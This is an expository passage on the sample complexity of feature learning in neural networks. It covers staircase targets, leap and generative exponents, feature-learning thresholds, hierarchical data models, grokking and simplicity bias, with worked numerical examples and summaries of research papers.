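Suppose a neuron starts with weights of about 1/√d on every coordinate. In the second target, the gradient on w₃ is proportional to w₁w₂, which is about 1/d, and the gradients on w₁ and w₂ are equally small. All three weights have to grow together from these small gradients, just as with the cubic. In the first target, the term x₁ gives w₁ a large gradient from the start. Once w₁ has grown, the term x₁x₂ gives w₂ a large gradient, because that gradient is proportional to w₁. Once w₂ has grown too, x₁x₂x₃ gives w₃ a large gradient.

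Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, call the first target a staircase and measure its steps by the leap, L. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any term introduces when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 3 for x₁x₂x₃ alone. For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and each new coordinate counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. The cubic He₃(x₁) therefore has a leap of 3, equal to its information exponent.

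One-pass training needs about d^max(L−1, 1) examples. In 1,000 dimensions, this means about a thousand for the staircase and a million for the product alone. A more complicated target can therefore need far fewer examples. A product of six coordinates needs about d⁵ examples, but adding the product of the first three as a separate term reduces this to about d². By this account, the data needed to learn a complex feature depend partly on whether simpler features that share some of its coordinates also help with the task.

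Abbe and colleagues tested the idea on inputs of 100 random ±1 values, with the target

x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄.

They trained both layers of a 300-neuron network together. The error fell in stages separated by plateaus as the network learned the four terms in order. The stages took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, in line with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. Their theorem is narrower than this experiment. It covers certain targets with Gaussian inputs, trains the layers separately, and guarantees the step-by-step learning only when the leaps increase. The rule for general networks is still a conjecture.

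Transforming the labels helps here too. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extend the generative exponent to several directions. Their algorithm finds some directions, adds the input's values along them to the label, and uses this enlarged label to look for more. The generative leap, again written s, is the highest exponent across these stages, using the best available transformation at each one. They show that max(d, d^(s/2)) examples are sufficient, and that low-degree polynomial methods need at least that many.

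For polynomials of Gaussian inputs, the generative leap is at most 2. So the product x₁x₂x₃, which costs one-pass training d² examples, needs only about d with a suitable method. The result changes if the label is only the sign of the product. A label with two values has no useful transformations, since they can only shift and rescale it, and the generative leap is then 3. The cost rises to about d^(3/2), or 32,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. Yes-or-no labels can therefore make a direction much more expensive to find than numerical ones. (With ±1 inputs, the product of a few coordinates is the sparse parity problem, a common test case for features that appear suddenly.)

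### When to stop training the first layer

The proof by Zhang and colleagues for targets with several directions explains how a two-layer network can learn from about d examples and why the length of training matters. Early in training, each neuron evolves almost independently, and every step roughly multiplies its weights by a matrix computed from the data, the average of ℓ′(0, y)·xxᵀ. Here ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, so the loss in effect transforms the labels. The matrix has large eigenvalues along the hidden directions and smaller ones along directions that come from random noise in the sample.

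Suppose each step multiplies one hidden direction by 1, another by 0.8 and a noise direction by 0.5. After 10 steps, their sizes are 1, 0.11 and 0.001, so the noise has almost disappeared and both hidden directions are still there. After 30 steps, the second hidden direction has also shrunk to 0.001, and the neurons all point along the strongest one. Training the first layer too briefly therefore leaves noise in the features, and training it too long removes features that the task needs.

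The method therefore stops training the first layer at an intermediate time and then fits the output weights. The required number of steps increases with d, so a fixed number is not enough in high dimensions. The theorem does not cover targets in which some directions become detectable only after the network has found others, and it assumes that the chosen loss reveals every hidden direction. The proof does not settle whether ordinary training, which updates all layers at once, keeps the weaker directions.

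### An exact threshold

"About d examples" could mean d/2 or 50d. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate the ratio of examples to input dimension, n/d, at which a two-layer network starts to find a hidden direction. They let n and d grow together, keep the number of neurons and hidden directions fixed, and use the full dataset for every training step of the first layer.

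Hidden directions can be easy or hard to learn. A direction is easy if some function of the label and the other hidden directions indicates, on average, whether the input is positive or negative along it. Under some conditions on the network, gradient descent starts to learn easy directions within a constant number of steps for any positive ratio n/d. It can't find hard directions in a constant number of steps, however large the ratio. If the target is z², for example, its only direction is hard because z and −z give the same label. If a target depends on two coordinates but doesn't change when they are swapped, their sum is typically easy and their difference hard.

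Once the network has learned the easy directions and the gradient has become small, training depends on the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. Each negative eigenvalue marks a direction along which the error curves downwards, so a small movement along it grows. Above a critical ratio n/d, the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose direction overlaps with a hard feature, and training can follow that direction. Below the critical ratio, none of the most negative directions overlaps appreciably with the feature.

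For y = z² without noise, the best possible algorithm needs n/d above 0.5. Montanari and Wang calculate that a single neuron needs about 6.0 with the common GeLU activation and about 3.6 with an activation that resembles z² near zero. In 1,000 dimensions, these ratios mean 500 examples for the best algorithm and about 6,000 and 3,600 for the two neurons. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the success rate rose sharply from near 0 to near 1 around the predicted values. For the GeLU neuron, choosing the starting weights with an optimal spectral method instead of at random cut the number of examples needed to about a fifth.

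The threshold therefore depends on the loss, the activation function, the width, the starting weights and the learning rate, as well as the target. These choices determine how the early steps in effect transform the labels. The transformation usually isn't the best one, which is one reason gradient descent needs more examples than the best algorithm. The threshold also changes during training. If the Hessian at the starting point decided the outcome, the GeLU neuron would need a ratio of only 4.35. After ten steps the required ratio is 5.85, and it levels off near 6. In those steps, the neuron only overfits its training examples, which seems to make the hidden direction harder to find.

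Montanari and Wang prove where the change in the Hessian occurs. Their simulations support the unproven hypothesis that this change decides whether gradient descent eventually finds the feature. Their theory assumes Gaussian inputs and fixed output weights, so the value of 6 doesn't carry over to a language model.

Near the threshold, the network also needs more training steps. Montanari and Wang trained a GeLU neuron on z² in 5,000 dimensions with different amounts of data. At n/d = 5, its overlap with the hidden direction stayed near zero throughout training. At n/d = 15, the neuron found the direction after about 100 steps, and at n/d = 10 after about 300. In both successful runs, the training error fell first, while the error on new data stayed high until the neuron found the direction. This delayed improvement is called grokking. A checkpoint from step 100 of the n/d = 10 run would look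 much like one from the n/d = 5 run, even though only the n/d = 5 run had too little data.

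## How do width, depth and the structure of the data change the amount needed?

With the standard 1/√N scaling, a wider network needs more examples to learn the same feature, but at any realistic width it still needs far fewer than a network with fixed features. Extra layers reduce the data needed if the label is correlated with the intermediate features, and may not help otherwise. When inputs are redundant, the number of examples needed can be almost independent of the input dimension d. The results on width come from a heuristic calculation backed by small experiments, and most of the theorems on depth and data structure concern artificial tasks.

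### The chance that a random network is already right

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, calculate the amount of data a network needs from the chance that random weights would already produce the target. They start with all the networks that random weights could give, then multiply the probability of each one by

exp(−E/2κ),

where E is its total squared error on the n training examples and κ sets how much error training tolerates. They then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Long training with weight decay and random noise in every step draws networks from this distribution, and theorists often use it as a stand-in for ordinary training.

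The factor exp(−E/2κ) is never larger than 1, and rescaling multiplies the probabilities by at most exp(nk/2κ), where k is the average squared error of a random network on one example. So if p is the chance that a random network matches the target, the chance after training is at most p·exp(nk/2κ). For this to be close to 1, the number of examples has to be at least about

n* = (2κ/k)·(−log p).

For example, if p is e^(−1,000) and both κ and k are 1, training needs at least 2,000 examples. "Matching" here means that the average product of output and target is about equal to the average squared target, a condition every accurate network must satisfy.

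### How many neurons should learn the feature?

The probability p is hard to calculate for most networks, so Rubin and colleagues look for the most likely way for a random network to succeed. One example is a two-layer network with N neurons, an S-shaped activation function and the cubic target t³ − 3t, where t = u·x. The inner weights have variance 1/d and the output weights have variance 1/N. By chance, M of the neurons may point along u, and Rubin and colleagues call these neurons specialised.

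A specialised neuron needs an overlap with u of about 1. A typical overlap is 1/√d, so this is an event √d standard deviations out, with a probability of about e^(−d/2). For M neurons, −log p is therefore about Md/2. The output weights of these neurons must also add up to about 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(M/N), which contributes another N/2M. Without the factors of ½, the cost is

Md + N/M.

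As the number of specialised neurons, M, increases, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The derivative of their sum with respect to M is d − N/M², so the sum is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it equals 2√(Nd).

When d = 100 and N = 10,000, the best M is 10 and the two terms are 1,000 each, for a total of 2,000. Fixed features cost d³, or 1,000,000. Only one neuron in a thousand has to learn the feature. (These costs are proportional to the number of examples, with a factor that depends on κ and k.)

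Widening the network raises the cost of learning the feature. With 100 neurons instead of 10,000, the cost is 200. Fixed features have a lower cost only when N is larger than about d⁵, which is 10 billion neurons in this case. With the 1/N output scaling described earlier, fixed features never have a lower cost. The second term becomes N²/M, about 1,000 of the 10,000 neurons specialise, and the cost is 200,000, compared with 10 billion for fixed features. The wide network therefore needs more data than under the standard scaling if κ stays the same.

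The network could also spread the feature over all its neurons by stretching each one slightly towards u. Rubin and colleagues estimate that the penalty for this is about (Nd)^(3/4), or 32,000 in the example, so the penalty for concentrating the feature is smaller. With ReLU, which has no upper limit, a single neuron can instead grow larger than usual. If its overlap is μ, the penalty is μ²d + N/μ², which has the same minimum as before. In their experiment, a few neurons grew large in this way in a two-layer ReLU network that had to give the sign of a product of two inputs. Two networks can therefore need the same amount of data to learn a feature but store it in different numbers of neurons.

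The same method also covers shared weights. Suppose a network applies the same 100 filters to 100 separate patches of 100 numbers each, so the input has d = 10,000 numbers. Learning a linear target then takes about d^(3/4), or 1,000, training examples, compared with 10,000 with fixed features. This agrees with an earlier calculation by a different method.

Rubin and colleagues tested the two-layer predictions for the cubic on ensembles of 300 small networks. With N = d, the number of examples the networks needed to begin matching the target grew in proportion to d, for inputs of up to about 80 dimensions. The threshold for matching was low, at a tenth of full alignment. In a second test with d = 40, the number of specialised neurons grew in proportion to √(N/d), as predicted.

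### Adding a layer

A three-layer network can learn the direction u in its first or second layer. The table shows the costs for the cubic. N₁ and N₂ are the widths of the two hidden layers, and M₁ and M₂ are the numbers of neurons in each that specialise in u·x. In the last row, every neuron in the second layer also carries a small amount of the cubic itself, and β is the sum of the squares of these amounts. The last two columns use d = 100 and N₂ = 10,000.

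| What the network learns | Cost | Lowest cost | N₁ = 100 | N₁ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed features) | d³ | d³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| u·x in the second layer | M₂d + N₂/M₂ | 2√(N₂d) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| u·x in the first layer, the cubic in the second | M₁d + N₁β/M₁ + N₂/β | 3(N₁N₂d)^(1/3) | 1,390 | 6,460 |

Leaving out the factors of 2 and 3, learning u·x in the first layer is cheaper when N₁ is less than √(N₂d), which is 1,000 here. With those factors, the limit is about 300. Fixed features are cheapest only if N₂ is greater than d⁵ and N₁N₂ is greater than d⁸. (The caption of the published table has the first condition the wrong way round, as d > N₂⁵.)

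If all the widths grow in proportion to d, both ways of learning the feature need a number of examples proportional to d, so the third layer doesn't improve on the two-layer network's scaling. Experiments with N₁ = N₂ = d agreed with this. In another experiment, Rubin and colleagues kept d and N₂ at 10 and widened the first layer. The number of specialised neurons in that layer at first grew roughly as N₁^(1/3). As the layer widened further, the feature moved to the second layer, and the first layer's neurons went back to looking almost random. Someone who inspected only first-layer neurons would find the feature in the narrow network and miss it in the wide one, even though both had learned it.

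The paper also studies one attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. The target is a sum over all pairs of tokens, where each term multiplies one number from the first token by two from the second. With T tokens, d numbers per token and H attention heads, learning the target takes about Td³ training examples with fixed features and about √(HTd³) if a few heads specialise. Doubling the length of the text therefore multiplies the number of examples needed with specialised heads by about 1.4. The two formulas are equal at H = Td³, so specialisation needs less data whenever H is below that, although the paper gives a stricter limit of √(Td³).

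In experiments with two heads, d = 8 or 16 and up to T = 720 tokens, the layer began to match the target at around √(Td³) examples. For T = 360 and d = 8, this is about 430 examples, while Td³ is about 184,000.

These estimates are weaker than theorems. The formula for n* is a proven minimum, but the values used in it come from comparing a short list of patterns, and an unlisted pattern with a lower value would reduce the requirement. The rules for how a feature passes from one layer to the next are also heuristic. Rubin and colleagues list further limits. The theory describes networks at the end of very long training, so it doesn't predict when a feature appears. It doesn't yet cover many features sharing the same neurons, or general convolutional networks and transformers. If κ is close to zero or the network uses the 1/N scaling, overfitting can make the bound too low to be useful.

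### Labels built from parts

The cubic depends on one direction, so a single hidden layer is enough to learn it. Depth should matter more when a label depends on parts made of smaller parts, as a face consists of eyes and a mouth, which consist of edges. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies an artificial version of this structure called the random hierarchy model.

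The data-generating model starts each example with a class label and replaces it with a pair of symbols. It then replaces each of those symbols with a pair of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels, which gives d = 2^L input symbols. (The model also allows groups larger than pairs.) Each symbol has m equally likely alternative pairs, called synonyms. For example, class 1 might become AB or CA, and A might become xy or zz. Exchanging xy for zz then never changes the class. The replacement rules are random, except that no two symbols share a pair, so the input always determines the class.

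They trained networks with more than L layers on different numbers of examples. The error fell below a tenth of the error of random guessing at about

n* = C·m^L,

where C is the number of classes. The number of different symbols made no difference. With 8 classes, 8 synonyms per symbol and 3 levels, n* is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, out of about 16.8 million possible inputs. Two-layer networks, tested on a two-level version, had to see a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs to do much better than guessing. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed far more data, even when their layers matched the hierarchy.

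The threshold is where the correlation between a single pair of input symbols and the class becomes visible. Suppose there are 8 symbols at each level, so that 64 pairs can appear at the start of the input. For a given class, three choices with 8 options each determine the first pair. This gives 512 routes, or 8 per pair on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number per pair varies by about √8, or 35%, so most pairs are more common in some classes than in others. Synonyms have the same frequencies in every class because they come from the same higher-level symbol.

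A network has to estimate these frequencies from its training examples. On average, one example in 512 starts with a given pair and belongs to a given class. Among 4,096 examples, there are about 8 of these, with a random error of about √8, which is again 35%. This error hides the differences between pairs until the network has more examples. It can then identify which pairs are synonyms and treat each group as one symbol, which leaves the problem with one level fewer.

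Cagnetta and colleagues also measured whether the trained networks had learned the synonyms. They replaced pairs of input symbols with synonyms and divided the resulting change in a layer's activations by the difference in activations between two random inputs. In the second layer, this ratio fell from near 1 towards 0 at about n* examples, for every combination of settings they tried. Higher-level synonyms also became interchangeable at about n*, but only in deeper layers. Well below n*, the network has no internal feature that represents "xy or zz".

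Depth doesn't help if these correlations are missing. With rules chosen to make every pair equally common in every class, deep convolutional networks mostly did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

The estimate for CIFAR-10 assumes 3 levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature. With 10 classes, this gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 images, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured either number in photographs, so the agreement is weak evidence for the model.

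The formula for n* came from experiments and the counting argument above. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from close to m^L examples. The network has one layer per level, groups its inputs in the same way as the hierarchy, and is trained one layer at a time. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more data is still a conjecture. The paper also points out that examples and labels alone generally don't determine the exact rules. Each layer learns a substitute that works equally well for the layers above, so even a successful network may not contain the symbols that generated its data.

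Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) note in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* that later work has extended the model to next-token prediction, transformers and diffusion models, which generate images. In next-token prediction, the next token takes the place of the class label. Two tokens whose branches meet only near the top of the hierarchy are more weakly correlated than close neighbours, so by the same counting argument, a language model should need more text to learn the structure that connects them.

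### Redundant inputs

Most of the theorems in the previous section assume that the inputs are independent of each other, but neighbouring pixels and related genes are not. Each image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, but Cornacchia and Massoulié cite estimates that the images vary in only about 15 independent ways.

In their own model, a few hidden variables, each equal to 1 or −1, determine the label. The network sees d inputs, divided into clusters, and every input in a cluster is a noisy copy of the same hidden variable. If mⱼ is the average value of input j when its hidden variable is 1, the total signal is V = m₁² + … + m_d². They prove that a two-layer network can learn any function of the hidden variables from about

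(log d)²·d/V

examples, ignoring factors that don't depend on d. If every input is a reasonably good copy, V is proportional to d, and only (log d)² is left. This merely quadruples when d goes from a thousand to a million.

This is because a random neuron already responds to the hidden variables. Suppose 1,000 inputs form four clusters of 250, and each input differs from its hidden variable 10% of the time, so mⱼ is 0.8. With random weights of variance 1/1,000, the copies in one cluster together change the neuron's input by about √(250 × 0.64/1,000) = 0.4. For a single hidden direction among 1,000 independent inputs, the corresponding overlap was 0.03 and shrank as d grew, but with four equal clusters it stays at about 0.4.

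The theorem covers a fixed number of hidden variables, and the numbers of neurons and training steps in its guarantee grow exponentially with that number. It also assumes a special polynomial activation function, only one training step on the first layer, and copies that are good enough. In earlier studies where V stayed constant as d grew, the number of examples was still proportional to d.

The effective-dimension formula given earlier implies that a kernel method should also benefit from inputs that vary together in this way, so the result doesn't necessarily show an advantage of feature learning over kernel methods.

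### A test on photographs

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, predict how many examples individual features need in a real dataset. They replace gradient descent with a simpler procedure that builds the network one layer at a time. If z is the current layer's activation for an input with label y, the procedure computes the matrix

C = average of y·zzᵀ over the training examples.

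The procedure keeps as learned features the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and usually also the average of y·z. A random nonlinear layer then expands these features into a new activation, and the procedure repeats. After the last layer, it fits a linear readout. Dandi and colleagues derive this procedure as an approximation to the early steps of gradient descent when the initial weights are very small.

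A feature becomes learnable when its correlation with the label, ρ, exceeds the noise in C. The noise is about r√(D/n), where D is the effective number of directions still available in the layer and r is their typical size. The threshold is therefore about

n* = r²D/ρ².

All else equal, a feature with half the correlation needs four times as many examples.

The first application is to an artificial target whose features are not linear in the inputs. With d = 100 inputs, the target has 10 hidden features, each a random quadratic function of the inputs. A quadratic function of these 10 gives one further feature, which determines the label. That last feature has degree four in the inputs, so a fixed kernel needs at least about d⁴, or 100 million, examples to do better than guessing. The layered procedure provably finds the 10 quadratic features from about d^2.5, or 100,000, examples. It then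 only has to solve a quadratic problem in 10 variables.

In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the features appeared and the error fell near this threshold. The construction builds on the three-layer analysis by Nichani, Damian and Lee. A two-layer network could also find the 10 features, but it would then have to fit a complicated function of all of them at once. Depth therefore reduces the data needed here by giving the network a second opportunity to learn features.

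To test this on real data, Dandi and colleagues sorted the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles. They ran the procedure on all the images and used the resulting eigenvectors as reference features. They then repeated it with the same random layers on 100 random subsets of each size and measured the squared overlap between each new eigenvector and its reference. As the subsets grew, the overlaps rose sharply, in roughly the predicted order and near the predicted thresholds.

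The agreement is loose. The researchers describe the bound as "qualitative and not tight" and recommend using it for orders of magnitude. They also calculated the thresholds from the full set of 60,000 images, which someone with only a small sample could not do. The overlap has to reach 1 as a subset approaches the full set, because the reference comes from the same images and the same random layers, so the informative part of each curve is how early it rises. In a similar test with convolutional networks, two eigenvectors with eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign could swap places between samples, so the researchers sorted the overlaps in each sample from largest to smallest. The sorted curves show how many features the procedure had recovered, but not always which ones.

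With few images or few training steps, the procedure's error on new images was similar to that of ordinary training by gradient descent, and sometimes lower. With longer training, gradient descent had the lower error. When Dandi and colleagues trained a four-layer network one layer at a time, each layer's main directions moved towards the procedure's features while that layer was training. Training all the layers together did not produce such clear stages.

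The procedure also misses features that ordinary training can find, because it uses only averages of y·z and y·zzᵀ. For the cubic t³ − 3t with independent Gaussian inputs, both averages are zero in the first layer, but gradient descent that reuses its examples can find the direction. A network may therefore contain a feature that the procedure can't detect from the same training data.

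## Why do some features appear suddenly, and which come first?

When a network's accuracy jumps suddenly, the feature responsible has often been developing in the weights for a long time. Researchers have shown this in small networks trained on artificial tasks, where they know exactly which feature to look for. When two features predict the label, networks tend to use the one that is easier to learn if they are trained on little data, and the one that predicts better if they are trained on more.

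### Growth behind a flat loss curve

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied sparse parity, in which each input is a list of random ±1 values and the label is the product of a few of them. With 50 values, three of them relevant, there are 19,600 possible triples. A guess that gets two of the three right is no better than one that gets none, because the product of any wrong set is uncorrelated with the label. (In the terms used earlier, the target has a leap of 3.)

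Researchers trained many kinds of network on fresh examples at every step. In almost all of them, the error stayed near 50% for most of training and then fell quickly to zero. Two results suggest that the networks were not searching randomly for the right inputs, although a random search would give a similar curve. A random search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but none of a million training runs did. Widening the network should also have shortened training, as running more random searches in parallel would, but beyond a certain width extra neurons made no difference to training time.

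Gradual change in the weights explains the plateau in the loss. In a single neuron with a sine activation, the weights on the relevant inputs grew throughout the plateau, and the loss began to fall only once they were larger than all the others.

From the start, the gradient is larger for the weights on relevant inputs, but the difference is small. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has 51 inputs and every weight equals 1, the label y is the product of four inputs, and the loss is minus the label times the output. The size of the gradient on weight i is the average of y·xᵢ, counting an example as zero if its inputs add up to a negative number. If xᵢ is relevant, it cancels out of the label, and y·xᵢ is a product of three inputs. Otherwise y·xᵢ is a product of five, which is less correlated with the sign of the sum. The gradient is about 0.0011 for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each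 of the others. Reducing the random error to 0.0011 takes nearly 400,000 examples.

Even without random error, the loss stays flat for most of training. Barak and colleagues prove this for a network that multiplies several weighted sums together, each with its own group of inputs. Suppose there are four groups of 100 inputs, with one relevant input in each, and all weights start at 1. The gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other three, so all four grow at the rate w³, while the irrelevant weights stay where they are. This gives

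w = 1/√(1 − 2t),

which becomes infinite at time t = 0.5. At t = 0.48, w is 5. The other 99 inputs in each group still add up to about 10 in either direction, so they usually drown out the relevant one, and the error is 49%. At t = 0.4995, w is about 32 and the error is below 1%.

In networks with 1,000 neurons and a polynomial activation function, the error fell steadily from the beginning, without a plateau. Whether a feature appears suddenly therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

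### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. This is a standard example of grokking, the delayed improvement described earlier.

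They then worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number a on a circle by computing cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), where k is a frequency. Later layers combine the positions of a and b to get the position of a + b. The score for each candidate answer c is roughly the sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine is 1 when c is correct, so the total is 5 if all five count equally. One frequency would not be enough. For an answer that is wrong by 8, frequency 14 gives 0.998, almost the same as for the correct answer, but the five together give only 1.4.

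These cosines and sines are the network's Fourier features. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The network therefore relies on these features, which a probe alone could not have shown.

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to define two measures of progress during training. The restricted loss is the loss when only these frequencies are kept in the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only these frequencies are removed, so it is low if the network has memorised its answers.

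| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The Fourier features form in the middle phase, while accuracy on new pairs is still poor. Accuracy jumps in the last phase, when weight decay removes the memorised answers that had been interfering with these features. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process in two-layer networks, where weight decay removes the frequencies that the final solution does not use. Someone judging the network by its test accuracy at epoch 9,000 would conclude that it had not learned to add, although most of the mechanism was already in place.

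Both measures can be calculated only after training, because they use frequencies that the researchers took from the finished network. Other networks use different frequencies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers and all available frequencies in simpler networks without attention. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

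### Too little data or too little training?

Nanda and colleagues found that the gap between training and test loss disappears with enough training pairs. Both losses still drop sharply after some number of epochs, but at the same time. Barak and colleagues saw the same when they trained on a fixed set of parity examples. Large sets produced no gap, intermediate sets produced grokking, and the network never found the relevant inputs when trained on the smallest sets.

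As with the GeLU neuron described earlier, a failed run can look like a slow one, and here the delay grows extremely fast as the dataset shrinks. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) largely avoided this problem in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* by taking a network that had already learned the general solution and testing whether that solution survived further training on less data.

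A network can fit its training pairs by memorising them or by using a general method, and weight decay favors whichever gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights for every pair added, while the general method needs the same weights for any number of pairs. Varma and colleagues therefore expected the general method to disappear below a critical dataset size, where memorising needs smaller weights. To check how weight size depends on dataset size, they trained some networks on random labels, which could only be memorised, and others on so much data that almost only the general method remained. The weights grew with the dataset in the memorising networks but not in the others.

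The main experiment used one-layer transformers and the same addition task. Varma and colleagues trained each network on all 12,769 pairs until it answered every one correctly, then continued training on a random subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. This happened even though nothing in the subset contradicted the general solution. The drop was sharp and came at the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as their explanation predicts.

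However, Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which solution the network finds. After ungrokking on 800 to 1,000 pairs, networks still answered about 70% of the test pairs correctly, while a network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach that level. A dataset can be large enough to maintain a feature but too small to produce it in a reasonable time.

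One network trained from scratch on 1,532 pairs reached 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. At least 6 of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 pairs ended at an intermediate accuracy, and Varma and colleagues suspect that accuracy in many of these would have risen further with more training.

### What causes the delay?

Varma and colleagues' explanation depends on weight decay, but grokking can happen without it. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while the overall size of its weights increased. Nanda and colleagues' transformers, however, did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

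Kumar and colleagues attribute grokking, the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, to lazy training. The network first fits its training examples with the features it has at initialisation, which generalise badly, and only later learns better ones. For a quadratic target in d dimensions, generalising takes about d examples if the network learns features and about d² if its features stay fixed, so grokking is possible between these two amounts. With fewer than about d examples, the network can't generalise at all, and with many more than d², the training and test losses fall together.

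They tested this by changing α, which scales the network's output and makes training lazier as it increases. With the data unchanged, raising α lengthened the delay and lowering α eliminated it, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. A poorer match between the initial features and the target also lengthened the delay, but it lowered the final error because the network had to learn better features.

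In this account, weight decay speeds up the move out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, then a slow drift towards the rich one, and reports that the transition comes later and is less sharp without weight decay. But according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it is still unclear whether the size of the weights itself causes the delay.

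Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, compare the change to compressed water vapour condensing, when droplets and vapour coexist for a while. In their theory, all neurons look random when there is little data. Past a threshold, some align with the hidden direction while the rest still look random, and with more data all of them align. If the other settings stay fixed, the threshold grows in proportion to √(Nd), as in Rubin and colleagues' later calculation. Both the theory and that calculation predict how much data a feature needs but not how long it takes to appear.

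These accounts are largely compatible. The effect of α is the best evidence that slow feature learning causes the delay. Ungrokking is harder to explain that way, since the network has already left the lazy regime when it loses the general solution. It fits circuit efficiency better, and also fits a phase transition, in which the favored state depends on the amount of data. A first-order transition could explain why the threshold differs between trained and untrained networks. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point, and a network might likewise stay in its current state after another becomes favorable. Varma and colleagues did not design their experiments to test this.

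### Which of two features does a network use?

In modular addition, the general solution competes with memorisation, but in other tasks it competes with a simpler feature that also predicts the label. For example, a network that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds can use the birds' shapes or the water in the background. The tendency to use the simpler feature is called simplicity bias.

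Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict the choice by treating learning as compression. Suppose you want to send someone the labels for n images they already have, using as few bits as possible. You can first send a rule that predicts the labels, and then whatever extra information is needed to get every label right. The total cost is

L + n·c,

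where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and c is the average number of extra bits per label. Their hypothesis is that a trained network uses the feature with the lowest total cost. With few examples, a small L matters most. With many, a small c does.

In their first experiment, the network has to say whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digit's shape always gives the right answer, and its colour gives the right answer for 75% of the images. A rule that is right 75% of the time needs 0.81 extra bits per label, a perfect rule needs none, and guessing needs one. The table assumes that describing the colour rule takes 20 bits and describing the shape rule takes 1,000. (These two numbers are only for illustration.)

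| Rule | L | c | Total, 50 images | Total, 500 images | Total, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 1 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Colour | 20 | 0.81 | 61 | 426 | 4,076 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Colour needs fewer total bits than guessing after about 106 images, and shape needs fewer than colour after (1,000 − 20)/0.81, or about 1,200. A more accurate shortcut delays the switch to shape. If colour were right 90% of the time, it would need only 0.47 extra bits per label, and the switch would come at about 2,100 images.

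The second experiment shows that more data can also move a network away from the feature that would work best on other data. Shape predicts the label correctly for only 85% of the images. The colour code is reversed in half of them, so colour alone is useless, but a watermark in the last column of pixels identifies which code applies. Colour and watermark together predict every label, but to use them the network has to memorise 100 watermark patterns, which makes L large. The compression account therefore predicts that the network will use shape with a moderate amount of data, and colour and watermarks with more. As predicted, the trained networks' reliance on shape rose and then fell as the dataset grew, even though shape would still work on images with unfamiliar watermarks.

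Marty and colleagues measured how much the networks relied on each feature by shuffling that feature among the test images and recording how much accuracy fell. They counted a switch when the drop for one feature overtook the drop for the other. Across all versions of the two tasks, the predicted and measured switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. As predicted, more watermark patterns delayed the switch away from shape, and noisier shape labels made it happen earlier. However, the networks switched gradually. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because each of its rules uses only one kind of feature.

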